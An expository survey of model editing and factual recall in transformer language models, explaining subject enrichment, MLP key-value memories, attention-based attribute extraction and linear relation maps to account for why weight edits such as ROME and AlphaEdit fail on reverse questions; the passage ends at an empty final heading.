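# Subject-keyed fact storage and why weight edits fail on reverse questions

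## What a stored fact and a weight edit are

Model editing means changing one fact in a trained language model by altering a small part of its weights, the numbers it learned during training. Most work on it concerns autoregressive models, which predict each piece of text using only the text before it.

Suppose an editor wants such a model to treat Paris as the capital of England. Before the edit, the model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". After the edit, it answers "England" to both this prompt and rewordings of it. But when asked "What is the capital of England?", it still answers "London".

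*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, by Xu, Ma and colleagues, uses this edit as the sample item for BAKE, a benchmark for edited models. The item lists "London" as the old answer and "Paris" as the answer a successful edit should produce, but it doesn't record a model's actual output. An answer like "London" is to be expected, though, because with AlphaEdit, a recent editing method, fewer than one in a hundred edits to an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 carried over to the reverse question. The paper also prints output from a model edited to make Hoagy Carmichael the songwriter of "Tainted Love". The model completed the sentence about Carmichael as intended, but it still gave Ed Cobb, the original answer, as the songwriter of "Tainted Love".

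Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object with a new one, o*, in this case England. A relation also has an inverse, written r⁻¹, that runs from the object back to the subject. The inverse of "capital of" is "has as its capital", so (Paris, capital of, England) and (England, has as its capital, Paris) state the same fact. A reverse question gives o* and asks for s. Only some relations give it a single right answer. For example, "Kafka has written" can end in *The Trial* or *The Castle*, and answering with one doesn't imply that the other is wrong.

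Researchers test weight edits with false facts, such as the English government being in Paris, because these make the test cleaner. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) chose false facts that the model scored well below the true ones, so that a high score after the edit could not be left over from before it.

### The parts of a transformer

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The name "Pietro Mennea" becomes four of them (Piet, ro, Men, nea) in an example from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and GPT-J has 28; much of the early work on factual recall used these two models. At each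 position i, layer ℓ does this:

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here a is the output of attention and m is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network that many papers call the feed-forward layer. Both outputs are added to the existing vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and point out that whatever a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

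Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over the positions and adds in a weighted mix of their information. The MLP works on one position at a time. At "Paris", its input is the vector at "Paris", so it can use context only if attention has already added it to that vector.

Autoregressive models also limit attention with a causal mask. Before normalising the attention weights, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives those positions a weight of zero. Each position can therefore attend only to itself and earlier positions.

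In "Paris is the capital of", the vectors at "Paris" are the same at every layer as in "Paris is famous for", because the mask blocks the later tokens, where the two sentences differ. So whatever the model computes about Paris at that position can't depend on the relation. When a name spans several tokens, only the last one can draw on the whole name. For example, nothing from "nea" reaches the vector at "Piet". The best-known editing methods intervene at this last subject token.

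"What is the capital of England?" contains no such position for Paris because the name does not occur in it. The nearest counterpart is the vector at "England", which can already carry some information from "capital of", since those words come before it.

### The MLP as a key-value memory

The same editing methods make their change in an MLP, and the reason goes back to a particular reading of what MLPs do. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the layer (without its bias terms) as

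FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

K and V are the layer's two weight matrices. They have the same number of rows, typically four times the length of x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The layer takes the dot product of x with each row of K to measure how well they match. The function f then sets negative results to zero (in the common ReLU version), leaving one coefficient per row. The layer multiplies each row of V by its coefficient and adds up the results. Geva and colleagues call the rows of K keys and the rows of V values. A key detects a pattern in the text so far, and its value is what the layer adds to the residual stream when that pattern appears.

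Their new contribution was to examine the keys and values of a trained model. They credit the analogy itself to Sukhbaatar and colleagues, who drew it in 2019, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces it back to the people who designed the transformer in 2017.

The model had 16 layers with 4,096 keys each and was trained on Wikipedia articles. Geva and colleagues sampled ten keys per layer and, for each of the 160, collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training set that activated it most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns in those beginnings. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. For example, one key in the first layer fires on text that ends in the word "substitutes", and one in the top layer on text about television shows.

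The evidence on values is weaker. The team converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top token matched the word that followed in the key's strongest example. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers. In higher layers, agreement rose to about 3.5%, which is thousands of times better than chance but leaves the great majority of values unexplained by this test. A layer also draws on many entries at once. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the rows, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. These results are evidence against the idea that a fact sits in a single labelled slot.

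Meng and colleagues, who introduced the editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treat the whole matrix, rather than each row, as the unit of storage. They take all the coefficients together, 4,096 in the model above, as one vector k, the key. The MLP's second matrix, its output matrix, multiplies k and returns a vector v, the value. On this view, the matrix holds a great many such pairs, superimposed in the same numbers. Work on editing mostly uses "key" and "value" in this sense.

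At "Paris", a given MLP layer produces a key, and its output matrix returns a value that helps later layers produce "France". In outline, an edit changes the matrix so that the same key returns a value that leads to "England", while changing the values for other keys as little as possible. Methods that select layers and edit them this way are called locate-then-edit methods, and they include ROME, its successor MEMIT, and AlphaEdit.

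### What an edit is for and how researchers score it

The practical case for editing is that training data go out of date and contain mistakes, and retraining a large model to fix a handful of facts is prohibitively expensive. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) accept this even in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, a severe critique of the field. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, add that editing can be used to remove sensitive information.

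Three tests have become standard. Efficacy is success on the very prompt that the editor used, generalization is success on paraphrases of it, and locality is the degree to which the edit leaves answers about other facts unchanged. For the Paris edit, BAKE supplies these prompts:

| Test | Prompt | Answer before the edit | Answer wanted after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Paris is the capital of | France | England |
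| Generalization | Paris is the political center of which country? | France | England |
| Locality | Palace of Versailles is located in | France | France |

Some papers call the same three properties reliability, generality and specificity. The field still uses them to define its goal. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its formal definition of editing on them, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) names them as the properties that the literature has traditionally evaluated.

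Papers use different scoring rules, so their numbers may not be directly comparable. Xu and colleagues count an edit as effective only if the new object is the model's top answer. On CounterFact, the dataset of false facts that came with ROME, Meng and colleagues require only that the new object be more probable than the old one, so an edit from "France" to "England" could pass with "England" at 2% and "France" at 1%.

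A high score on one test is weak evidence that an edit worked. Meng and colleagues ran 7,500 CounterFact edits on GPT-2 XL and measured locality on neighbouring subjects, meaning other subjects for which the old object is correct. The unedited model preferred the correct object on 78.1% of those prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact reached 100% efficacy and 87.9% on paraphrases, but lowered the score on neighbours to 40.4%. ROME also reached 100% efficacy, with 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on neighbours. On these three measures, ROME had nearly solved the problem.

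But none of the prompts in the table starts from England. The first two contain "Paris", and the one about Versailles only checks that the edit hasn't changed other facts. A model can pass all three and still answer "London" when a prompt starts from England. An edit that takes effect only where "Paris" occurs in the text should even do well on locality, because it doesn't affect prompts without that word, which is also why the answer "London" doesn't change.

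### A changed fact or a changed response

A weight edit might change what a model holds true, or only its response to one cue. We can say it changes what the model holds true if the new fact turns up wherever the old one would have. This definition need not imply anything about minds.

Hase and colleagues see a gap between the stated goal of model editing and its practice. The goal is for the model to absorb a new fact and keep the rest of its output consistent with it, a problem philosophers call belief revision. In practice, an edit changes the output for one prompt. Hase and colleagues also doubt that there is always a belief to revise, since a language model may behave more like a simulator of many different speakers, or like a database that people curate, than like a single believer. The right consequences of an edit can also be unclear even in principle. If Paris is the capital of England,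 England might have annexed France or just moved its parliament, and no benchmark could fairly mark either answer wrong. The reverse question avoids most of this trouble because "England has Paris as its capital" restates the edited fact, so nobody has to work out a remote consequence.

Some direct evidence supports the pessimistic answer. Liu and colleagues describe an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited models also produced "English" when prompted with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". All nine methods they tested collapsed on negated prompts like this one, on all four datasets. I would not put much weight on this result alone, because an unedited model may handle "is not" badly too.

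In the converse experiment, the team made the edit with the negated sentence, "is not English", and the edited models also completed the plain prompt with "English". The words between the name and the new object seem to have made little difference, as we would expect if the edit had tied "Darrieux" to "English" regardless of the claim connecting them. Scores also fell sharply when the models were asked whether the new fact was true or false, a question whose answer is not the edited word.

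In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether implanted facts carry over into other tasks. For example, after implanting the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. AlphaEdit did consistently poorly, while fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents written around the false fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, often worked. The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaEdit, because each "fact" was a story of several paragraphs that the team had to split into single-sentence edits. But fine-tuning also changes weights, so if it can implant a fact that the model then uses in an oven program, the shallowness of edits comes from something narrower than weight changes in general.

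In their paper introducing ROME, Meng and colleagues call its edits "directional" and warn that changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same sentence turned around takes two edits. Models that learn "A is B" in ordinary training also often fail on "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. The answer "London" might therefore mean that the edit was too narrow and changed only a cue, or that the model stores any fact in one direction and the edit was stored the same way. Which explanation is right depends on how an unedited model gets from "Paris" to "France".

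## How early layers load a subject's attributes onto its last token

An unedited model gets from "Paris" to "France" in two main stages. Its early layers add information about Paris to the vector at the last token of the name. Later layers copy the part needed to complete the prompt to the position where the model predicts the next word. Most of the evidence for the early stage comes from experiments in which researchers interfere with a model as it runs and measure how its answer changes.

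### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, a method from Meng and colleagues, runs one prompt through the model three times. An example prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual while the researchers record the vector at every position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject's embeddings, the vectors that its tokens start with. The model has now lost much of the information about which landmark the prompt names, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
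3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but replace a single vector, at one position and one layer, with its copy from the clean run. Everything after that point computes as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carries information that leads to the answer.

Repeating the restoration run for every position and layer shows which vectors matter. The noise has to be strong, because weak noise barely changes the answer and leaves little to restore. The team used noise three times the normal spread of the embeddings.

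The team traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The right token had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, a loss of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at the last subject token in layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 points on average, almost half of the loss. (An appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0%, a gain of only about 6.5 points, so the exact figure is uncertain.) Vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, as expected, since the model's prediction is read from there. The strong effect at the subject's name was new. It persisted when the team also corrupted the token after the subject, so it isn't just a side effect of restoring the last corrupted token.

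To measure how much attention and the MLPs each contribute to these vectors, the team restored their outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. The need to restore many layers at once suggests that the information builds up gradually across them.

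In a further test, they restored a clean vector at the last subject token but froze the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of it. It seems that a clean vector from a low layer identifies the subject but the MLPs above still have to turn it into something that leads to "Seattle", whereas by the higher layers they have already done this. Freezing attention instead did not produce this difference between low and high layers.

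These averages have exceptions. The decisive token is "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", when GPT-2 XL places Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo, and "Windows" when it names the maker of Windows Media Player. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the model seems to rely mostly on "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of a fact about her.

Tracing identifies vectors that carry useful information during a run. Researchers disagree about whether it can also identify which weights to edit.

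### What the vector contains

Causal tracing doesn't reveal what the vector at the last subject token contains. To find out, Geva and colleagues took vectors from intermediate layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and applied the conversion that normally turns the final layer's vector into token probabilities. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the vector at the end of "Iron Man" gives high scores to "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger", "comics", "armor" and "Stark". At layer 22 of GPT-J, the vector at the end of "Joe Montana" gives high scores to "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

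To measure this over many subjects, the team defined an attributes rate. For each subject s, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention s, split them into tokens and discarded common words and fragments. This left a set A(s) of candidate attributes, about 1,150 tokens on average for GPT-2 XL, or roughly 2% of its vocabulary. Then:

attributes rate = (number of the vector's top 50 tokens that are in A(s)) / 50

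At the last subject token, the rate rises through the layers and approaches 50% in both models. In the middle and upper layers, it is far higher at this token than at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the end of the prompt. The token embeddings account for little of this. The average of a subject's token embeddings scores 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, and the best single token scores 19.3% and 28.6%. So the layers must add most of the attributes, a process that Geva and colleagues call subject enrichment.

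They then used sublayer knockout to find out whether the MLP or attention sublayers add the attributes. They zeroed the MLP outputs at the last subject token over ten consecutive layers and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Knocking out early MLPs cut the rate by about 88% on average. If 25 of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject, a cut of that size would leave about three. Knocking out attention in the same way cut the rate by less than 30%.

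The team also looked at individual MLP values, the vectors that a layer adds when their keys match. For the ice hockey player Brett Hull, one of the most active values in layer 4 promotes "League", "Hockey" and "NHL". For Leonard Bernstein, another value in the same layer promotes "violin", "opera" and "Orchestra". These values look more like topics than facts about one person, which fits the earlier evidence that a fact isn't stored in a single slot. But the team picked the examples by hand and did not measure how common such values are.

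Converting hidden vectors into vocabulary words works best at the last layer and gives only an approximate picture of earlier vectors. Some of the rise in the attributes rate could therefore come from more accurate readings rather than new information in the vector. Geva and colleagues reply that the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. The knockout result is stronger evidence against this explanation because it compares vectors at the same layer, where the conversion is the same.

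The method can also miss information. In GPT-2 XL, the vector for the hockey player Mark Messier gives "Jr", "Sr" and "era" at layer 25, and "Hockey" and "NHL" only at layer 35. Yet the strongest effect in causal tracing was around layer 15 of the same model. The MLPs between those layers may still be retrieving most of the attributes, or the attributes may already be there in a form that the vocabulary doesn't show.

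The set A(s) contains any uncommon word that Wikipedia uses near the subject, so a high attributes rate isn't a count of known facts. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". If the top tokens for a product include "Apple", we still can't tell from them whether Apple made the product or only sold it.

### What happens when the relation comes first

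When the subject comes first, as in "Paris is the capital of", the causal mask keeps the vector at "Paris" from depending on later words, so the same vector has to serve questions about the country, the river or the mayor. Subject enrichment makes this possible because the model can load many attributes at the name and select among them in later layers.

Other prompts put the relation before the subject, as in "The headquarter of WWE is in", which Geva and colleagues used. Attention can then carry "headquarter" into the vector at "WWE", so the model could in principle look up only the location. They found that information about the subject moved to the end of the prompt at the same layers in both orders.

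*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tests this more directly. It examines how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, recalls which sport an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. The original prompts opened with a worked example about golf, which gave the model a strong hint about the kind of answer before it reached the name. When the team removed the example and gave the model only the name, they could still read the sport from the vector at the end of the name, with only a small loss of accuracy. The model had therefore looked up the sport without any sign that a sport would be relevant.

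In another post in the series, however, Google DeepMind found that earlier text does have some effect. It cut ordinary passages down to their last five tokens and compared the resulting vectors with those from the full passages. In early layers the two were very similar but not identical, and they diverged gradually over roughly the first ten layers. A relation that comes before the subject can therefore leave some trace in the subject's vector. The trace made little difference for athletes and their sports, but that test covered only three sports, a narrow sample of what a model knows.

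In "What is the capital of England?", the early layers load attributes of England, presumably including London, and any trace of "capital of" should favour London further. This process does not load the attributes of Paris.

### Attempts to explain the lookup itself

In *Fact Finding*, Google DeepMind tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how the MLPs get from an athlete's name to a sport, which went beyond locating the lookup. The team found that for names of two tokens, attention in the first two layers copies the first name to the position of the surname, where the model adds the two together. MLP layers 2 to 6 then convert the sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. When the team removed later attention and all text before the name, the classifier was right for 85% of athletes at layer 6 and for up to 94% with more layers, compared with a third for random guessing.

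The addition creates a problem for the MLPs. If f is the "basketball" score that they compute from a name, and f is linear, then:

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

If a linear lookup gives high scores to the two real players, it must give the same total to the two names made by swapping their surnames. The MLPs must therefore respond to combinations of first and last names, as a logical AND does. A single neuron can do this by computing, for example, ReLU(michael + jordan − 1), which is positive only when both inputs are 1.

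The simplest hypothesis was that many such neurons work side by side, each recognising certain full names and adding every known fact about the person in one step. In a third post, Google DeepMind tested three of its predictions, and all of them failed:

- If the neurons work side by side, the layers shouldn't depend on one another. But cutting the connections between MLP layers did significant damage.
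- If one neuron adds all the facts about a person, the same neurons should matter for each fact. The team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects of a neuron on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts whose answers were both years.
- If a neuron computes the AND itself, its response to the combination should arise in its own activation function. The team measured this response as E(A and B) − E(A only) − E(B only) + E(neither), where E is the average activation, A is the first name and B the surname. This comes to 1 for an AND and 0 for a linear response. Among neurons that directly affected the answer, the activation function accounted for a median of only about 23% of the total. Earlier layers had already done most of the work.

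The team's other hypothesis, "hash and lookup", allows for intermediate steps. The first few MLPs would scramble each name into a nearly unique code, so that "Michael Jordan" no longer resembles "Michael Smith", and later MLPs would map the codes to sports. The MLPs do go 60–70% of the way to removing the additive structure of names. But if the early layers only scrambled names, nobody could read the sport from those layers better than by chance, and the layers would process known and unknown names alike. Instead, the sport became steadily easier to read from layer to layer, and known names produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones. A mixture of scrambling and lookup remains possible, but the researchers found it very hard to test.

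One neuron in layer 5 responds more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. Silencing it made the model noticeably worse at predicting "baseball". But it also fires on unrelated text, such as the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

The researchers say they mostly failed at the ambitious version of their goal. There may be little to find, because knowing one athlete's sport barely helps predict another's. A network that memorises athlete-sport pairs has no general rule to follow, and training can spread the pairs over thousands of neurons in any arrangement that works.

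*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the knowledge that Michael Jordan is a basketball player as a link between two concepts inside the model. The experiments on Pythia traced this link only from the name to the sport, so they are no evidence that it also works from "basketball" to "Jordan", as the word "link" might suggest.

### Where the pattern changes

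Meng and colleagues found similar traces in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, though early attention at the last subject token played a larger part than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that these models must gather the parts of a name in just one or two layers because they have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model recalled correctly. GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed the familiar pattern, in which early MLPs have the largest effect at the last subject token. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention had the larger effect, and most of it came from the fourth layer. Depth alone can't explain the difference, because the LLaMA model has 16 layers and the Qwen model has 28.

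The team's own tests partly contradict this. Replacing the output of those early attention layers with its corrupted version barely reduced the effect in the Qwen models, but doing the same to early MLPs reduced it substantially in GPT and LLaMA. Choe and colleagues conclude that this operation fails to suppress attention properly. They then zeroed five layers at a time and counted related words among the model's top tokens, and this again favoured attention. They may be right, but neither result shows that attention stores the facts. If early attention in Qwen assembles the name, as it does in Pythia, restoring it would help recall and removing it would hurt recall, even if the MLPs stored every fact. The four models the team describes in detail also have at most 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models.

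This pattern breaks more clearly when the subject is in a picture. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) covers LLaVA-style models, which extend a language model to accept images. In all the text-only models tested, early layers were active at the subject's tokens and later layers at the end of the prompt, as in GPT-2 XL. In the image versions of these models, only the later activity remained. The early MLPs that retrieve facts about a written name apparently did not do so for the same kind of subject in an image. A model can therefore store a fact in its weights and still fail to retrieve it if the early layers at the relevant position don't receive an input that triggers the lookup.

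## How attention picks out the attribute that was asked for

The early layers load many attributes onto "Paris", but completing the prompt "Paris is the capital of" requires only the country. Attention has to carry the country to the last position, here "of". Researchers study what attention moves there, and when, by blocking some of its connections or breaking its output into components.

### Blocking the path to the last position

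Geva and colleagues used a method they call attention knockout, which sets the attention score between two positions to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. One position then receives nothing directly from the other at that layer. They blocked the last position from attending to either the subject's tokens or the remaining tokens, which express the relation. Each knockout covered nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it had completed correctly.

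Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens in lower layers cut it by 35% to 45%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject. By the time attention copies from "Paris", the vector at "of" probably already reflects that the prompt asks for a country.

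The team blocked several layers at a time because a knockout can miss information that crossed at an earlier layer. Such misses would make a connection look less important than it is, so they can't explain the large drops.

### What attention delivers

Attention might deliver the answer itself or only something that later layers turn into the answer, and the drops are consistent with both. To find out which, Geva and colleagues took the vector that attention adds at the last position in each layer and converted it into scores for every token in the vocabulary. If the top token matched the model's final prediction, they counted it as an extraction event.

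In GPT-2 XL, 68.2% of the prompts had an extraction event in the attention output of at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for the MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention rate to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the non-subject tokens lowered it to 31.5%. The rate was 44.4% when the last position could attend only to itself and the last subject token, so these two positions hold much of the information needed for extraction. Roughly a third of the correct answers had no extraction event in attention, but the test is strict because an answer could build up over several layers without ranking first in any of them.

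Attention makes the requested attribute more prominent than it was in the subject's vector. At extraction events, the attribute's average rank in that vector was 999.5, in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and it ranked first in attention's output. A few very poor ranks could inflate that average, though, and the conversion to vocabulary can miss attributes the vector already contains.

Extraction also depends on subject enrichment, the earlier stage that adds attributes to the subject's vectors. The team replaced the subject vectors that attention reads in later layers with those from layer 0, 1, 5, 10 or 20. This lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. Doing the same for the other tokens lowered the rate less, so those tokens seem to need little processing before attention can use them.

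### Facts in the attention weights

An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side. Each head computes its own attention weights and has its own matrix for transforming what it copies, and the layer adds up their outputs. Geva and colleagues tested whether these matrices contain facts. For each head, they computed

G = Eᵀ · W_VO · E

where E holds the token embeddings and W_VO is the head's combined matrix. Each entry of G shows how strongly the head promotes one token when it copies from another. They then checked whether the correct attribute was among the ten tokens that the head promotes most for any token of the subject's name.

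At least one head passed this test in 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads held hundreds of them. Because the test uses raw embeddings, the MLPs cannot have supplied these associations. The test is only an approximation, since when the model runs, a head receives vectors that earlier layers have already changed, but it is good evidence that MLPs aren't the only place where a model stores facts. An edit to an MLP leaves any such mapping from "Paris" to "France" in place, so the new value has to outweigh it.

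### Adding up partial answers

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found that several components in Pythia 2.8B each promote a range of tokens, and the model outputs the right answer because it is the one they all promote. This is less selective than attention using the relation to pick out one attribute and leave the rest behind.

They relied on the fact that a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. The conversion from vectors to token scores is also approximately linear. They could therefore calculate how much each head raised a token's score by copying from the subject, and how much by copying from the relation. This gave three types of head:

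- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their effect on the correct answer from the subject as from the relation. They promote attributes of the subject, including ones that the prompt didn't ask for.
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They promote many possible answers to the relation, such as a range of countries, regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads draw on both.

The MLPs at the last position act much like relation heads, and raise the whole class of possible answers without favouring the right one.

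Take the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". What the heads copy from "The Colosseum" promotes both Italy and Rome, and what they copy from "country of" promotes Italy, Spain and other countries. With invented scores, the sum might look like this:

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "The Colosseum" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| From "country of", including the MLPs | 2 | 0 | 2 |
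| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

If these were the only three tokens, the model would give Italy a probability of about 84%, Rome 11% and Spain 4%. Both contributions are needed, because the first can't separate Italy from Rome and the second can't separate Italy from Spain.

Subject heads promote irrelevant attributes in practice. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one head significantly raised the score of "basketball". When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the main relation heads with outputs from other prompts, performance did not fall on average, which is what we would expect if those heads ignore the subject. But their dataset was small and written by hand, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. Preliminary results also suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

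This account can also explain extraction events. Geva and colleagues scored the summed output of a whole attention layer, so the correct token could rank first even if no single head had selected it.

### Copying the name and looking up the answer later

Attention could also copy the subject's name to the last position and leave the lookup to later layers. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe such a process in GPT-2 small. They compare it to calling a function, get_capital(X), in which attention supplies the argument X.

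They combined 15 countries with 15 prompt templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is". To find which heads mattered, they replaced each head's output with its average over prompts about various countries and measured the effect on the correct capital's score. Layer 9, head 8 (L9H8) and layer 10, head 0 (L10H0) had the largest positive effects. The more these heads attended to the country, the more their output pointed towards the country's name. At the last position, the country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

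The country was still ahead of the capital after attention in layer 10, so the MLP in that layer must have put the capital ahead. The MLP's output looked unrelated to either name when converted to vocabulary, so Lv and colleagues used a regression to split that output into rescaled copies of the MLP's inputs plus a constant vector. Within the plane defined by the output directions for the country and the capital, this constant had a cosine similarity of 0.946 with the direction from the country to the capital.

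The function analogy is a little too strong for this constant. A regression constant is the same for every prompt, so it can favour capitals over countries but can't pick Rome rather than Madrid. That choice has to come from somewhere else, and L9H8 is one candidate. Its matrix mapped some country names to their capitals even when applied only to the name's raw embedding. If so, the MLP would work much like the MLPs in Pythia, making a class of answers more likely while other components supply the specific one.

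### Recall just before the answer

More recent work separates what a model adds at the entity's name from what it retrieves at the last position. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out that replacing or deleting vectors also destroys whatever earlier layers had put there. They instead fine-tune a model on new facts, then run the original model with the fine-tuned weights swapped in only at chosen token positions.

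The main dataset contained 1,000 invented films with real actors and about ten training texts for each. A typical test prompt was "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and the team counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the top five tokens. They tested four models with between 1.2 and 2.8 billion parameters:

- With the fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name and at the last token, the original model performed nearly as well as the fine-tuned one.
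- With those weights everywhere except these two places, accuracy was close to zero.
- In some models and prompts, either place was enough by itself. The last token worked much better alone in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, while GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment at the name.

So a model can retrieve a newly learned fact at the last token even if the original weights processed the subject's name and added nothing about the new film. This second route may help explain why giving attention unenriched subjects reduced extraction but did not eliminate it.

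The team then looked for the weights behind this late recall. They trained one model on each pair of actors in a single order, and another on both orders. Because of the reversal curse, the first model learned the kind of sentence but not the fact in the direction tested. The team then copied weights from the second model into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama 3, copying the attention output matrix and the MLPs worked nearly as well as copying all the attention and MLP weights.

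Geva and colleagues had found that knocking out attention does more harm than knocking out MLPs. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference between the two teams' results to their own less destructive method. They also studied facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning, while Geva and colleagues studied associations from pretraining. Both results could hold if attention must carry information in either case but fine-tuning writes much of the new fact into late MLPs. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on twenty real Wikipedia articles about new films, each route was weaker alone, but the two together still came close to full performance.

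### Relations as linear maps

All these components together turn a subject's vector into an answer, and for some relations a single matrix can approximate the whole computation. Let s be the vector at the last subject token in a middle layer, and let o be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximate the layers in between as

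o ≈ βWs + b

Each relation has its own W and b. W is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each component of o changes when each component of s changes slightly. The team averaged it over eight example facts. The vector b is the average of o − Ws. The number β, which is greater than 1, compensates for W's tendency to underestimate the size of changes.

They tested the approximation on new subjects by checking whether its top token matched the full model's. It matched for a majority of subjects in 48% of the 47 relations. For company CEOs, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named the right CEO for 69 companies. The approximation did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, perhaps because there are too many possible answers for one layer to encode linearly.

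These maps can also recover an attribute that the subject's vector carries but the model doesn't output. The team wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence a third time. The correct answer, "London" in this example, was the model's top token only 2% of the time. When the team applied the relation's map to the vector at the last mention of the subject, the correct answer came first 54% of the time and was in the top three 71% of the time.

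The success rate varies just as widely in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues measured 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026). They argue that the difference comes largely from the subject's vector. To test this, they built a linear readout from the prompt "{} is known for", with no information about any relation. They recorded how highly it ranked the answer the model gives when asked about a particular relation.

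Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the success of the linear maps. The maps for fathers and mothers did even worse than the ranking predicted, and the map from first names to genders did better, presumably because it has only two possible answers. The success rates may be somewhat too high, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each map using the same subjects on which they scored it. If they are right, how easily a model retrieves an answer depends heavily on how prominent that answer is in the vector of the entity that the prompt names, which in a reverse question is the object.

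### Running the map backwards

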